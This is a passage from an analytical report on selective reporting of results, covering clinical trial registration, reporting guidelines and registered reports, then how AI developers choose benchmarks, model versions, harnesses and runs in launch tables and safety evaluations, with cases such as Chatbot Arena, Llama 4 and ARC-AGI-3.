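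These percentages do not apply directly to selective reporting. Most of the retractions involved problems with the data, whereas a selectively reported trial usually has genuine data and may distort a meta-analysis less. But such a trial is harder to catch, because there is often no notice for a reviewer to find.

### A common practice comes to look acceptable

Researchers learn how to report a trial partly by reading published ones. Most of the trials that COMPare checked had undeclared changes, and the journals corrected only one. A young researcher who reads those journals could reasonably conclude that such changes are acceptable. Jüni and colleagues feared the same effect on companies. They argued that unless the reanalysis of CLASS circulated as widely as the original, the industry would feel no need to correct the record in future cases.

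The evidence for this mechanism is indirect. The trialists Smyth and colleagues interviewed were generally unaware of the harm their omissions could do. This fits the idea that they were following custom, but it doesn't show that they had learned the custom from uncorrected papers.

### Tracing a result and notifying those who used it

The methods of these studies can be combined into a procedure for a single trial:

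1. Write down the published result, the result under the original plan, and the dated document that proves the difference.
2. Find everything that cites the paper, using at least two databases. Xu and colleagues used Google Scholar and Scopus. Search for guidelines by topic as well, because databases of journal articles do not include all of them.
3. Sort the citing documents into those that pooled the number, those that relied on it for a statement or recommendation, and those that mentioned the trial in passing. Set the last group aside.
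4. Repeat the search for each review that pooled or relied on the result.
5. Recalculate each pooled estimate.
6. Write to the people responsible, starting with current guidelines and with reviews whose conclusions change.
7. Record whom you contacted and when, what they replied, and whether a notice appeared.

For the fourth step, it helps to keep one list of documents and another of which document cites which, as *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence* did for reviews on diet and heart disease. Free software can draw the network from these two lists. Some chains will never reach any data. *Widely cited global irrigation statistics lack empirical support* marked every chain that ended in a document that gave no source for the claim or did not contain it.

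For CLASS, the search would find the Johns Hopkins Arthritis Center's *Celecoxib (Celebrex®) Long-Term Arthritis Safety Study (CLASS)*, a web page that introduces it as a six-month trial, treating the selected period as the trial's design. *Efficacy and Safety of COX-2 Inhibitors in the Clinical Management of Arthritis*, a 2011 review, cites CLASS as showing that celecoxib significantly reduced major gut side effects. A 2022 review, *NSAIDs and Cancer Resolution*, also describes what happened in the first six months. By contrast, *Haemoglobin decreases in NSAID users over time* correctly gives the length of treatment as up to 15 months.

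A request to correct the 2011 review should be limited to its sentence about CLASS. The review also cites other reviews that found celecoxib easier on the gut than older drugs, and that conclusion may be right even though CLASS did not establish it.

Recalculation should begin by reproducing the published result. Xu and colleagues did this, then removed the retracted trials. If someone has recovered a selectively reported trial's planned result, as PACE's critics did, it is better to substitute that result than to remove the trial. Suppose a review pools three equally large trials of a treatment for pain, each with a standard error of 2 points. Two found benefits of 2 and 3 points. The third reported a benefit of 8 points at six weeks, but its planned result, at three months, was 1 point.

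| Third trial | Pooled benefit | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As published | 4.3 points | 2.1 to 6.6 |
| Removed | 2.5 points | −0.3 to 5.3 |
| Corrected | 2.0 points | −0.3 to 4.3 |

Excluding the trial removes the exaggerated number but also discards a real unfavourable result, so the estimate remains a little too high. If the planned result is unavailable, the reviewer will need a sensitivity analysis instead.

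Notifying authors has had disappointing results so far. In one experiment, researchers e-mailed authors whose reviews or guidelines, 86 in all, had used one or more of 27 retracted trials, most of them about osteoporosis. They received replies about 44. A year later, there had been public action, such as a notice or a letter, on only nine of the 86, and five of those nine had no link to it. Readers had been alerted for only four of the 39 publications whose findings would probably have changed substantially without the retracted trials. Writing to up to three authors instead of one raised the reply rate from 40% to 63%, but did not increase the number of corrections. Copying in the editor made no difference to either. Because the researchers sent e-mails about every publication, we can't tell how many of the nine actions would have happened anyway.

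In *Notifying Authors That They Have Cited a Retracted Article and Future Citations*, DeVito, Cunningham and Goldacre randomly divided about 16,000 retracted articles into two halves. They sent nearly 247,000 e-mails to authors who had cited articles in one half, and the other half served as the control group. Over the following year, both halves received new citations at practically the same rate. Yet 81% of the authors who answered a survey question had not known about the retractions. One possible explanation for the similar rates is that the e-mails went to people who had already cited an article, while many of the new citations came from people who had not.

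Both experiments concerned retracted papers, which an editor had already ruled unreliable. Authors may be even less willing to act on a stranger's complaint about a paper that has not been retracted. In the osteoporosis experiment, some authors replied that their review was too old to revisit or that they lacked the resources to redo the analysis. The e-mails had not included a recalculated result, and including one would at least answer the objection about resources.

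## What has been tried to prevent it, and how well it worked

Corrections are rare, and they reach few of the people who have already used a result. Journals, funders and governments have therefore tried to prevent selective reporting. Curry, Mercado-Lara and colleagues (2025), in *Ending publication bias*, call past efforts against publication bias "fragmentary and largely unsuccessful", but some remedies have worked better than others. The remedies differ in how much they burden researchers and in whether anyone checks compliance.

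| Remedy | What researchers have to do | Who checks | Main cost to researchers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prospective registration | Enter the planned outcomes in a public registry before the first participant joins | Many journals ask for an entry but rarely compare it with the paper | Paperwork, and less freedom to explore the data |
| Reporting guideline | Cover every item on a checklist in the paper | The journal, if anyone | Time, and space in the paper |
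| Legal duty to post results | Fill in results tables in a registry, usually within a year | A regulator | Time, and worry that posting will interfere with a journal article |
| Data sharing | Give other researchers the anonymised data | Often nobody | Preparing the data and handling requests |
| Registered report | Submit the plan to a journal before collecting data | The journal's reviewers, before and after the study | A wait before the study can start |

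### Prospective registration

Registration lets other people catch researchers who switch outcomes, but it doesn't prevent switching. It has become normal for new trials. Hopewell and colleagues report that the number of registered trials rose substantially after the ICMJE made registration a condition of publication. By 2019, 53 of 82 surgical journals in one survey required it before enrolment.

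Speich, Taji Heravi and colleagues, in *Nonregistration, Discontinuation, and Nonpublication of Randomized Trials*, followed 347 trials that ethics committees in four countries had approved in 2016. They worked from the committees' files, so they could include unpublished trials. Only 20 trials (6%) were never registered, but the researchers counted late registration as registration. In a random sample of 50 systematic reviews, only 26% of the 423 included trials had been registered in advance, although these were mostly larger trials and accounted for 60% of the patients.

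*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) provides the most striking evidence that registration changes results. It covers 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. None of the earlier trials had been registered before publication, and all of the later ones had.

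Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular outcome other than the primary one. If researchers had been free to present any of these as the main result, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48% to 56%) could have looked positive, depending on whether the 12 include the two that succeeded on their primary outcome. That is close to the earlier success rate of 57%. Selective reporting could therefore have produced that rate, but Kaplan and Irvin did not compare the earlier papers with their protocols to see whether it had.

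They did rule out some other explanations. About 60% of the trials in both periods used a placebo, so the later drugs were not tested against tougher comparators. A loss of industry support cannot explain the fall either, because 23 of the 25 later trials had industry support.

Even so, a before-and-after comparison is weak evidence, because many other things changed around 2000. The registered trials all came later than the unregistered ones, so the effect of registration can't be separated from that of the date. Ordinary heart care was improving, for example, which left less room for a new treatment to help. NHLBI was also directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. A stronger study would compare registered and unregistered trials from the same years, or introduce the requirement at different journals in random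 order.

The two groups of trials also measured different things. About half of the earlier trials had a stand-in measure, such as blood pressure or the width of an artery, as their primary outcome, compared with four of the 25 later ones. A drug can often improve such measures without preventing heart attacks or deaths. But this can't be the whole explanation either, because among the trials that counted illness or death, the share showing a benefit still fell from 7 of 14 to 1 of 21.

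The timing of registration is a bigger problem. ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, and 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded before then. Most of those 18 probably registered after they had started. Registration may have made it harder to switch outcomes at publication, but it can't have committed those trials to specific outcomes before they began.

Other evidence on registration requirements is mixed. *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) cites one study in which the requirements reduced the bias towards drug sponsors. It also cites an unpublished study that compared p-values in medical journals before and after the requirement and found no change near the significance threshold.

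### Detailed plans in economics

Economists can compare registrations that include a detailed plan with those that don't. The American Economic Association has run a registry for randomised trials since 2013. It requires only a minimal entry, but researchers can add a pre-analysis plan, which states their hypotheses and how they will test them. About half do, and nobody vets the plans.

Brodeur and colleagues collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles on randomised trials, published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. They looked for signs of p-hacking, which means trying different analyses or selecting results to get a significant p-value. One of their methods compares how many results just reach the significance threshold with how many just miss it. The two numbers should be similar if the range around the threshold is narrow enough, so a surplus of results that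 just reach it suggests that researchers or journals have been selecting significant results.

Registration alone made no detectable difference to p-hacking or publication bias, but articles with a pre-analysis plan showed less of both, at least around the 5% threshold. This is consistent with the problem of vague entries in medical registries.

The result is only a correlation, and just 44 of the articles had a plan. Researchers chose whether to write one, and careful researchers may be more likely to write one and less likely to p-hack. Brodeur and colleagues warn that the benefit might disappear if journals made plans compulsory. They also counted a trial as registered if researchers registered it before it ended, so some may have registered when they already had most of their data. Plans also vary in quality, and Ofosu and Posner (2021), in *Pre-Analysis Plans*, judged that the 195 early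 plans they examined were not comprehensive enough to serve their purpose.

A pre-analysis plan also doesn't ensure that the planned results become available. *Beyond Publication Bias* (Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues, 2026) listed 5,048 hypotheses from 317 trials that economists had registered between 2015 and 2017. Eight to nine years later, results were available for an average of only 42% of each trial's hypotheses. The average was 44% for trials with a pre-analysis plan and about 41% for the rest.

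Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues found that 64% of the available results were not statistically significant. In political science, *It must be very hard to publish null results* (Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock, 2026) found that fewer than 2% of statistical articles reported only null findings in their abstracts. The two studies differ in method as well as field. Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues counted a result wherever it appeared, even outside the main text. The 2% figure is based on abstracts, so it excludes any paper with one significant finding in its abstract, even if the paper reports many null results further on.

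The researchers then ran a randomised experiment to find out what would persuade authors to supply the missing results. They e-mailed one group of authors a blank results form and a second group a form they had filled in as far as they could. A third group received the pre-filled form and an offer of research assistance or money, and a control group received nothing. The blank form had no effect on the share of hypotheses with results. The pre-filled form raised it by about 6 percentage points, and the offer added nothing to that.

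Of the 6-point gain, only 2.5 points came from results that had not been public before. The rest came from results that the team had missed because they were hard to find, or had judged inconsistent with the registered hypothesis. Still, anyone who writes to authors about missing outcomes should probably send a table with specific gaps to fill instead of a general reminder.

In their replies, authors also explained why results were missing for 653 hypotheses. About half of these hypotheses had no data, because the programme had failed or never started, or because nobody had collected any. Null findings were about as common among the newly available results as among those already available. This suggests that authors had not left results out mainly because they were null, though the comparison rests on only 27 trials.

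*Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans in Experimental Economics* (Imai, Toussaert and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of articles with a preregistered experiment in 19 leading journals rose from seven in 2017 to 190 in 2023. The 519 experimental economists surveyed for the paper gave the time involved and the need to explore the data as main reasons against preregistering, and fewer than a quarter wanted their professional association to make it compulsory. Seventy percent said they check the plan at least some of the time when they review papers. That is about twice the share of medical reviewers who said they had looked at a trial's registry information, but the questions were different and people may overstate how often they check.

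### Reporting guidelines and checks by journals

Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *CONSORT 2025 statement*, set out the 30 items that a report of a randomised trial should now cover. Four of them bear directly on selective reporting:

- Item 2 asks for the registry, the trial's registration number and the date of registration.
- Item 3 asks where readers can find the protocol and, new in this version, the statistical analysis plan.
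- Item 10 is the rule on declaring changes of plan, which covers analyses as well as outcomes.
- Item 26 asks, for every primary and secondary outcome, how many participants in each group the analysis included and how many had data at each time point.

A paper that follows all four gives readers most of what they need for the comparison that COMPare had to do by hand.

The evidence that CONSORT improves reporting comes mostly from comparing journals. A review of 50 evaluations, covering 16,604 trials, found that journals that endorse CONSORT reported trials more completely on 25 of 27 checklist items. But endorsing journals may attract better-organised research teams or employ more editors, and Hopewell and colleagues accept that nobody can prove the endorsement caused the difference. Endorsement doesn't guarantee compliance, since the five journals in COMPare's audit had all endorsed CONSORT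 and still published dozens of trials that broke it.

One way to help journals notice switched outcomes is to show reviewers the registered ones. The PRE-REPORT trial (Jones, Adams and colleagues, *Peer Reviewed Evaluation of Registered End Points of Randomized Trials*) tested this in 13 medical journals. All the journals started with their usual procedure, then switched to the new one in random order. After the switch, reviewers of a trial received a sheet with its registration date, its enrolment date and the primary outcomes registered when enrolment began. Editors could see the sheet too. The reviewers did not know they were part of an experiment.

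The sheet made no clear difference. The published primary outcome matched a clearly defined, prospectively registered one in 40 of 105 papers (38%) under the usual procedure and in 27 of 68 (40%) with the sheet. The modelled effect of the sheet was a fall of 6 percentage points, with a 90% confidence interval from a fall of 27 to a rise of 15, so a moderate benefit is still possible.

PRE-REPORT gave reviewers a difficult task. Of the 173 published trials, 56 had registered late or not at all. By the time reviewers see these trials, it is too late to register them in advance, so the journal can only reject them or publish them with the flaw. Of the 117 trials that had registered in time, 67 (57%) had a matching primary outcome, which left 50 for reviewers to correct.

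The experiment also tested only whether providing information helps, because the journals did not have to act on it. An editor could refuse to accept a paper until the authors had reported every registered outcome or explained why it was missing. That would take journal staff time and require another revision from the authors. PRE-REPORT doesn't show whether this would work, but it suggests that giving busy reviewers another document is not enough.

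### Legal duties to post results

The United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom all have laws requiring trial results to appear in a registry within 12 months of the trial's completion. The American law, passed in 2007, allows fines of up to $10,000 a day, a limit that has since risen with inflation, but the FDA did not issue its first formal notice of non-compliance until 2021. The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation, which covers drug trials, requires a summary of the results, whatever the outcome, and a second summary for lay readers. It leaves penalties to the member states. The British regulations, made in 2025, also cover drug trials.

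Posting results in the American trial registry can reduce selective outcome reporting more directly than journal publication does, because an empty results table is easy to see. Readers still have to check that the tables cover the outcomes registered before the trial.

Companies post trial results in registries far more often than universities and hospitals do. In the sample that Speich and colleagues followed, 153 of 181 industry trials (85%) had results in a registry by mid-2024, compared with 17 of 166 other trials (10%). Results were available in a registry or a journal article for 92% of industry trials and 66% of the others. The laws on posting don't cover every trial in the sample, so these figures are not exact compliance rates. Posting may not be legally required for a trial of surgery or psychotherapy, and such trials are less likely to have an industry sponsor. Large companies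 also have staff to handle the paperwork.

Posting results is much rarer worldwide. *Improving the reporting and use of trial results in clinical trials registries* (2025) covers 201,265 randomised trials that started between 2010 and 2022, drawn from six registries, one from each World Health Organization region. Only 17% had posted any results. Some of the later trials would not have been due to post yet, and many others had no legal duty to.

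In the same study, 86% of the 225 people surveyed who had registered trials knew that they could post results, so ignorance is not the main obstacle. They cited the time and effort involved, and the fear that posting would interfere with publishing an article. That fear is largely unfounded at journals that follow the ICMJE's rules, which do not treat results tables in a registry as prior publication. Researchers also get little credit for posting, since only about half of the 70 surveyed users of trial evidence had ever used registry results. One reason was distrust of data that had not been peer reviewed.

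### Data sharing

Data sharing can discourage selective reporting indirectly, because researchers who know that others can reanalyse their trial have more reason to report it fully. CONSORT added an item in 2025 asking authors to state where and how others can get the anonymised data and statistical code. Some large funders, including the American National Institutes of Health, now require researchers to share data, and several leading journals require a data-sharing statement.

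A data-sharing statement is much easier to provide than the data. Hopewell and colleagues report that the data from most trials are still not shared, and that many authors who promised during the Covid-19 pandemic to share theirs did not. One of their example statements of good reporting makes access depend on the chief investigator's agreement. Authors can therefore satisfy the CONSORT item and still refuse to give a critic the data, much as PACE's university tried to do.

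Sharing data is a burden, especially for small teams. Patients' consent forms have to allow it, and someone has to remove identifying details, which can be difficult to do completely. The data also need a dictionary that explains each variable, and often a contract that forbids recipients from trying to identify patients. But articles with shared data tend to receive more citations, which benefits the researchers.

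### Registered reports

In a registered report, a journal accepts or rejects a study before its results exist. The authors first submit the introduction and methods. Reviewers can ask for changes to the plan, and if they are satisfied, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results, as long as the authors follow the agreed plan. The authors then collect the data, and the reviewers are responsible for checking the finished paper against the plan. The promise to publish removes much of the motive for selection, because the journal can no longer reject the paper for a null result.

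Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

The gap of 52 percentage points may not come entirely from less selective reporting. Researchers may choose this format for hypotheses they already doubt, such as earlier findings they are trying to replicate, since those with a safe hypothesis have less need of a promise to publish. Randomly assigning studies to the two formats would settle the question, but Scheel and colleagues had to compare papers whose format the researchers had chosen. Still, it is hard to believe that 96% of psychologists' hypotheses are right, so the ordinary papers must reflect a good deal of selection of some kind.

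Preregistration without a promise to publish seems to do much less. Researchers matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar studies that had no preregistration. On average, 69% of the results in the preregistered studies were positive, compared with 68% in the others. The effects were somewhat smaller in the preregistered studies, but chance could explain the difference. Preregistration was associated with better planning. The typical preregistered study had 216 participants, compared with 116 in the typical comparison study. The 69% is not directly comparable with the 44% for registered reports, because this study counted many results per paper, not just the first hypothesis.

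The main drawback of a registered report is delay. Authors have to write much of the paper and get through peer review before they can collect any data, which is awkward if a grant is running out or the event they want to study is about to happen. But they get the reviewers' criticism while they can still change the design, and they know the work will lead to a publication. Imai and colleagues surveyed experimental economists and found that most favoured the format, but fewer than a quarter supported compulsory preregistration.

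## How selection enters AI developers' evaluation reports

AI developers test their own models, usually without a registered plan, and decide which results to publish. When a developer releases a model, it normally publishes an announcement with a table of benchmark scores for the model and its rivals, and often adds a system card that also covers safety tests. According to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025), publishing such results builds public trust and lets outsiders examine the methods. But outsiders can examine only the methods that the developer describes.

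### Six choices behind a score

Each score in a launch table depends on several choices, most of which have a rough equivalent in clinical trials.

| The developer chooses | Nearest clinical equivalent | Where the likeness fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which benchmarks to show | Which outcomes to report | Outsiders can often run a missing benchmark themselves, but nobody can go back and measure a missing outcome in patients |
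| Which version of the model to test | Which dose to test | Picking the best version is normal product development, as long as customers get that version |
| Which harness and settings to use | How staff deliver the treatment | A trial's protocol describes the treatment, but a model has no standard harness |
| Which tasks to count | Which patients to include in the analysis | Anyone with access to the tasks can put the excluded ones back |
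| Which run to report | Which time point to report | Testers can repeat a run as often as they like, and the best run sometimes answers a useful question |
| Where to get rivals' scores | Which comparison group to use | A trial treats both groups under the same conditions, but a launch table may copy a rival's score from the rival's own report |

Launch tables also don't name a primary outcome. COMPare could show when a trial had demoted its main outcome, since a dated document named that outcome. A developer that never names a main benchmark can lead with whichever one its model did best on, and readers have nothing to compare that choice with.

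The chance to repeat a test is an advantage over medicine, but repeating one is not always possible. Some benchmarks and harnesses are private, and one run of a difficult benchmark can cost tens of thousands of dollars. Developers also rarely give outsiders the early model versions they used in safety tests.

### Which benchmarks

In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded every benchmark that 11 leading developers mentioned in 2025 launch announcements. They found 231 benchmarks across 139 releases, though 27 of the releases mentioned none. Of the 231, 146 (63.2%) appeared in the announcements of only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most common, a set of competition mathematics problems called AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements, and the tenth most common appeared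 in about a quarter.

Developers report different benchmarks, so a customer comparing two models may find few that both developers reported. This variety also makes it hard to notice when a developer drops a benchmark between releases.

Baack and colleagues think it unlikely that the announcements include everything the developers ran, but they had no access to the internal results, so they can't show that developers hide bad ones. Some of the variety has innocent causes. Benchmarks stop being useful once most models get nearly everything right, and the sample includes models that generate images, audio or video, which need their own tests.

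Other findings are only suggestive. Developers had wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' results. They also changed how they described what a benchmark measures. LiveCodeBench's creators describe it as a test of programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements presented it that way. Others used it as evidence of reasoning, and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". This resembles keeping the same questionnaire in a trial but changing what its score is said to measure.

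None of the 231 benchmarks tested safety. Developers usually put safety results in system cards, which Baack and colleagues did not include, so the figures describe how developers advertise models, not everything developers disclose.

### Tasks, runs and rivals in one model card

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) explains many of the other choices. Google took its rivals' scores from their reports, or from public leaderboards when a developer had not reported one. For SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, Google warns that the developers used different harnesses. Google's harness made several attempts at each bug and used the model's judgement to choose between them. Its score of 63.2% is therefore not directly comparable with OpenAI's 69.1%.

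The number of attempts can change a model's score by more than the gap between rival models. On AIME 2025, the card lists xAI's Grok 3 at 77.3% for single attempts and 93.3% when the answer was the most common one among 64 attempts. Gemini scored 83.0% on single attempts, which is above Grok 3's first score but below its second. Google put the two kinds of score in separate rows, so readers can compare scores of the same kind.

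Google also removed five of the 81 challenges in a hacking benchmark and two of the seven in a test of AI research skills, because they needed internet access, which Google does not allow in these tests for security reasons. This reason is plausible and unrelated to the scores. The model solved 75 of the remaining 76 hacking challenges, or 99%, but if it would have failed all five that were removed, its success rate on the full benchmark would have been 93%.

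The card also compares two versions of the same model. Google describes their performance as similar, with a significant improvement in code for the newer one. The newer version did worse on nine of the 11 benchmarks that have scores for both, mostly by a point or two. One of the nine was SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. Readers can see this only because Google published the whole table. If it had shown only the two scores that improved, both on coding tests, every number would still have been accurate.

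### Which version: private tests on Chatbot Arena

Choosing between versions is harder to detect when the rejected ones leave no public record, as happened on Chatbot Arena. Visitors to this website enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the votes to score each model, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. Developers often advertise their models' ranks.

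Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that developers could test several unreleased versions of a model on Chatbot Arena under false names, then publish only the score they preferred. They identified 27 private versions from Meta and 10 from Google that were tested between January and March 2025. Meta's total was 43 when they included a separate leaderboard for images. They found no private versions from academic laboratories.

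To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two versions of a larger model that had done about equally well in their own tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Many of the researchers work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclose this and say they began the study after noticing that the site showed visitors one of Cohere's models less often than rival models.

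LMArena, the company that runs the site, published *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, which disputed much of the paper. The company said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for. It had tested nine versions for Cohere in early 2025. It also argued that helping developers find their best version is useful, and that chance could explain the difference between the two identical copies' scores because their confidence intervals overlapped.

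The sharpest disagreement was about how much testing multiple versions raises the best score. In one passage, Singh and colleagues report that testing 10 versions raised it by about 100 points in their simulation. In another, they report about 50 points for 20 versions. LMArena objected that these numbers depend on how much the simulated versions vary, which the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

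### The arithmetic of picking the best

The effect of luck is easy to calculate. Suppose a developer tests 27 versions that are all equally good. Each version's score will differ from its true level by chance, and the standard error measures the typical size of that difference. To estimate the best score, find the level that all 27 have an even chance of staying below. Each version must then stay below it with probability

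0.5^(1/27) = 0.975.

If the scores are normally distributed, that level is 1.95 standard errors above the true score. The best score is slightly higher on average, about 2.0 standard errors above the true score.

Singh and colleagues' confidence intervals for the identical copies imply a standard error of about 11 points. LMArena's estimate implies about 5, which makes sense because more votes make a score more precise.

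| Equally good versions tested | Expected excess of the best, in standard errors | If the standard error is 11 points | If it is 5 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 13 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 17 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.0 | 22 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.2 | 25 | 11 |

Luck alone therefore gives a developer with 27 equally good versions about 10 to 22 points. This is much less than in the simulation, but in the experiment with identical copies, a 17-point gap was enough to pass four models. Most of the gain comes from the first few versions, so a limit of 10 versions would remove only about a quarter of the gain from having 27.

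A 17-point gap between identical copies is ordinary noise, as LMArena says. A developer who publishes the best of many scores takes advantage of that noise, so LMArena's point doesn't answer the objection.

The simulated gain of 100 points from 10 versions would require scores with a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than luck can produce with this many votes. Most of the variation would have to come from real differences between versions, so the developer would have found a better model as well as a luckier score. For example, if real differences and luck each have a standard deviation of 10 points, the scores have a standard deviation of about 14. The best of 27 versions will then score about 28 points above the mean on average, with half of that lead coming from real differences and half from luck.

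New votes gradually remove the part of a score that is due to luck, as LMArena pointed out. If a launch score rests on 2,000 votes, another 2,000 will leave about half of that excess in the combined score. LMArena planned to mark a model's score as "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes if more than 10 versions had been in testing at the same time, but the launch publicity may be over by then.

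### Llama 4

Meta ran its 27 private tests shortly before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. Its announcement gave a high Chatbot Arena score for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. This was not the version people could download. Singh and colleagues note that Chatbot Arena did not guarantee that a model on its leaderboard was the same as the public one.

Some critics also accused Meta of training Llama 4 on benchmark questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, publicly denied this within days and attributed uneven early results to software that still needed adjusting.

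In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. This is consistent with Al-Dahle's earlier denial of training on the questions. LeCun is not an ideal witness, because he said he had almost nothing to do with the Llama models after the first one, and he was leaving after disagreements over the company's direction. Still, his account fits the known mismatch on Chatbot Arena.

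If a developer tests several versions of a model and reports the best score on each benchmark, the results may not describe any single version. Suppose one version scores 80 in mathematics and 60 in conversation, and another scores 65 and 75. The developer can advertise 80 and 75, although neither version achieves both. A clinical trial would do the same if it reported pain relief from patients on a high dose and side effects from patients on a low dose.

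### Which harness: the dispute over ARC-AGI-3

The harness can change the result completely, even when everyone uses the same version of a benchmark. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games whose rules players must work out without instructions. The score depends on how many actions a model needs compared with people. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, publishes some of the games and keeps others semi-private.

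OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this low score to two features of ARC Prize's harness. After each move, the harness deleted the model's private reasoning, leaving only a record of the moves and some brief notes. When the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI changed both settings so that the model kept its reasoning and the software summarised a long history instead of cutting it off. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

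OpenAI argued that its settings are the better test because they match how it trains the model and how its products run. In those products, the model retains its earlier reasoning. OpenAI benefits from this argument, but it published both scores and described the changes, and any customer can use the same settings.

ARC Prize had chosen a simple harness because it wanted to compare all models under the same conditions, and because a simple harness makes their weaknesses easier to see. It also believes that a future AI with general, human-level abilities should be able to solve the games with such a harness.

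ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's case. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowed general settings that every customer can use. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when developers use different settings, but considered this acceptable if they clearly report the settings and the cost.

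The headline of that article shows why parity matters. In it, The Decoder compared OpenAI's 38.3% with 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The first score comes from OpenAI's harness on the public games, while the second is a record score on the benchmark and probably comes from the semi-private games. GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher on the public games than in its official result, so the comparison may favor it.

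The gap was even larger for a later model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results on the semi-private games for six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts. The second harness keeps the model's reasoning and summarises long histories, much as OpenAI had proposed.

| Reasoning effort | ARC Prize's standard harness | Harness with the developer's memory features |
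| --- | --- | --- |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The headline scores, 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the second, are each the best of six and come from different effort levels. At max effort, the scores are 62.7% and 98.6%. Picking the best score made a large difference with the standard harness but little with the second, where all six scores are close together. Someone free to choose both the harness and the effort level could truthfully have published any of 11 different scores, from 17.5% to 99.9%, for the same model on the same games.

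The second column is more useful to a customer deciding whether to use GPT-6 Astra, because it is closer to what the product does. The first column is better for comparing models under identical conditions, but it isn't neutral, since the scores of models trained to rely on their earlier reasoning drop more when the harness deletes that reasoning. ARC Prize now reports both results with labels.

### Safety tests reverse the incentive

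Developers also test whether a model could help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. A low score is favourable here because it supports releasing the model without expensive safeguards. More attempts, better tools and a well-designed harness would all raise the score, so a developer can get a more favourable result by putting less effort into the test. Drug trials have a similar problem with side effects, since staff who don't ask patients about them will record fewer.

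Good elicitation takes time, money and skill, so a developer that hurries will run a weak test and underestimate its model without intending to. The incentive also varies within a release. Google DeepMind's launch table for Gemini 4 includes three cybersecurity benchmarks alongside those for science and long documents. A high score there helps to sell the model, but a high score on similar skills in a safety test would be a warning.

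Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro contains an example of selection. To judge whether the model could speed up AI research, Google used RE-Bench, a set of research engineering challenges that take a skilled person several hours each. A score of 0 means no improvement on a poor starting solution, and 1 means matching a good human one. According to AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Google first reported a score of about 0.15, counting only one attempt at each challenge. In the version of 9 May 2025, Google said it had corrected the result to 0.73 after recalculating it with the method of METR, which created RE-Bench.

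Google's later technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), explains the method. The model gets 32 hours for each challenge, split into either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours, and its score is based on the best run. This is best-of-n selection, as on Chatbot Arena, but here it can be justified. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) distinguishes a model's average performance from the best it can achieve with enough resources, and a safety test needs to measure the best. Someone using a model for research could run it many times and keep the best result, provided they could tell which result was best. In one challenge the model could not see its score, so Google used the average of the runs.

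The score rose almost fivefold, but Google still concluded that the model had not reached the level of concern. Google also kept text in the updated card that describes the model as "far from matching human performance" and achieving roughly 10–30% of it on average. That may be true of an average run, but it doesn't fit well with a score of 0.73.

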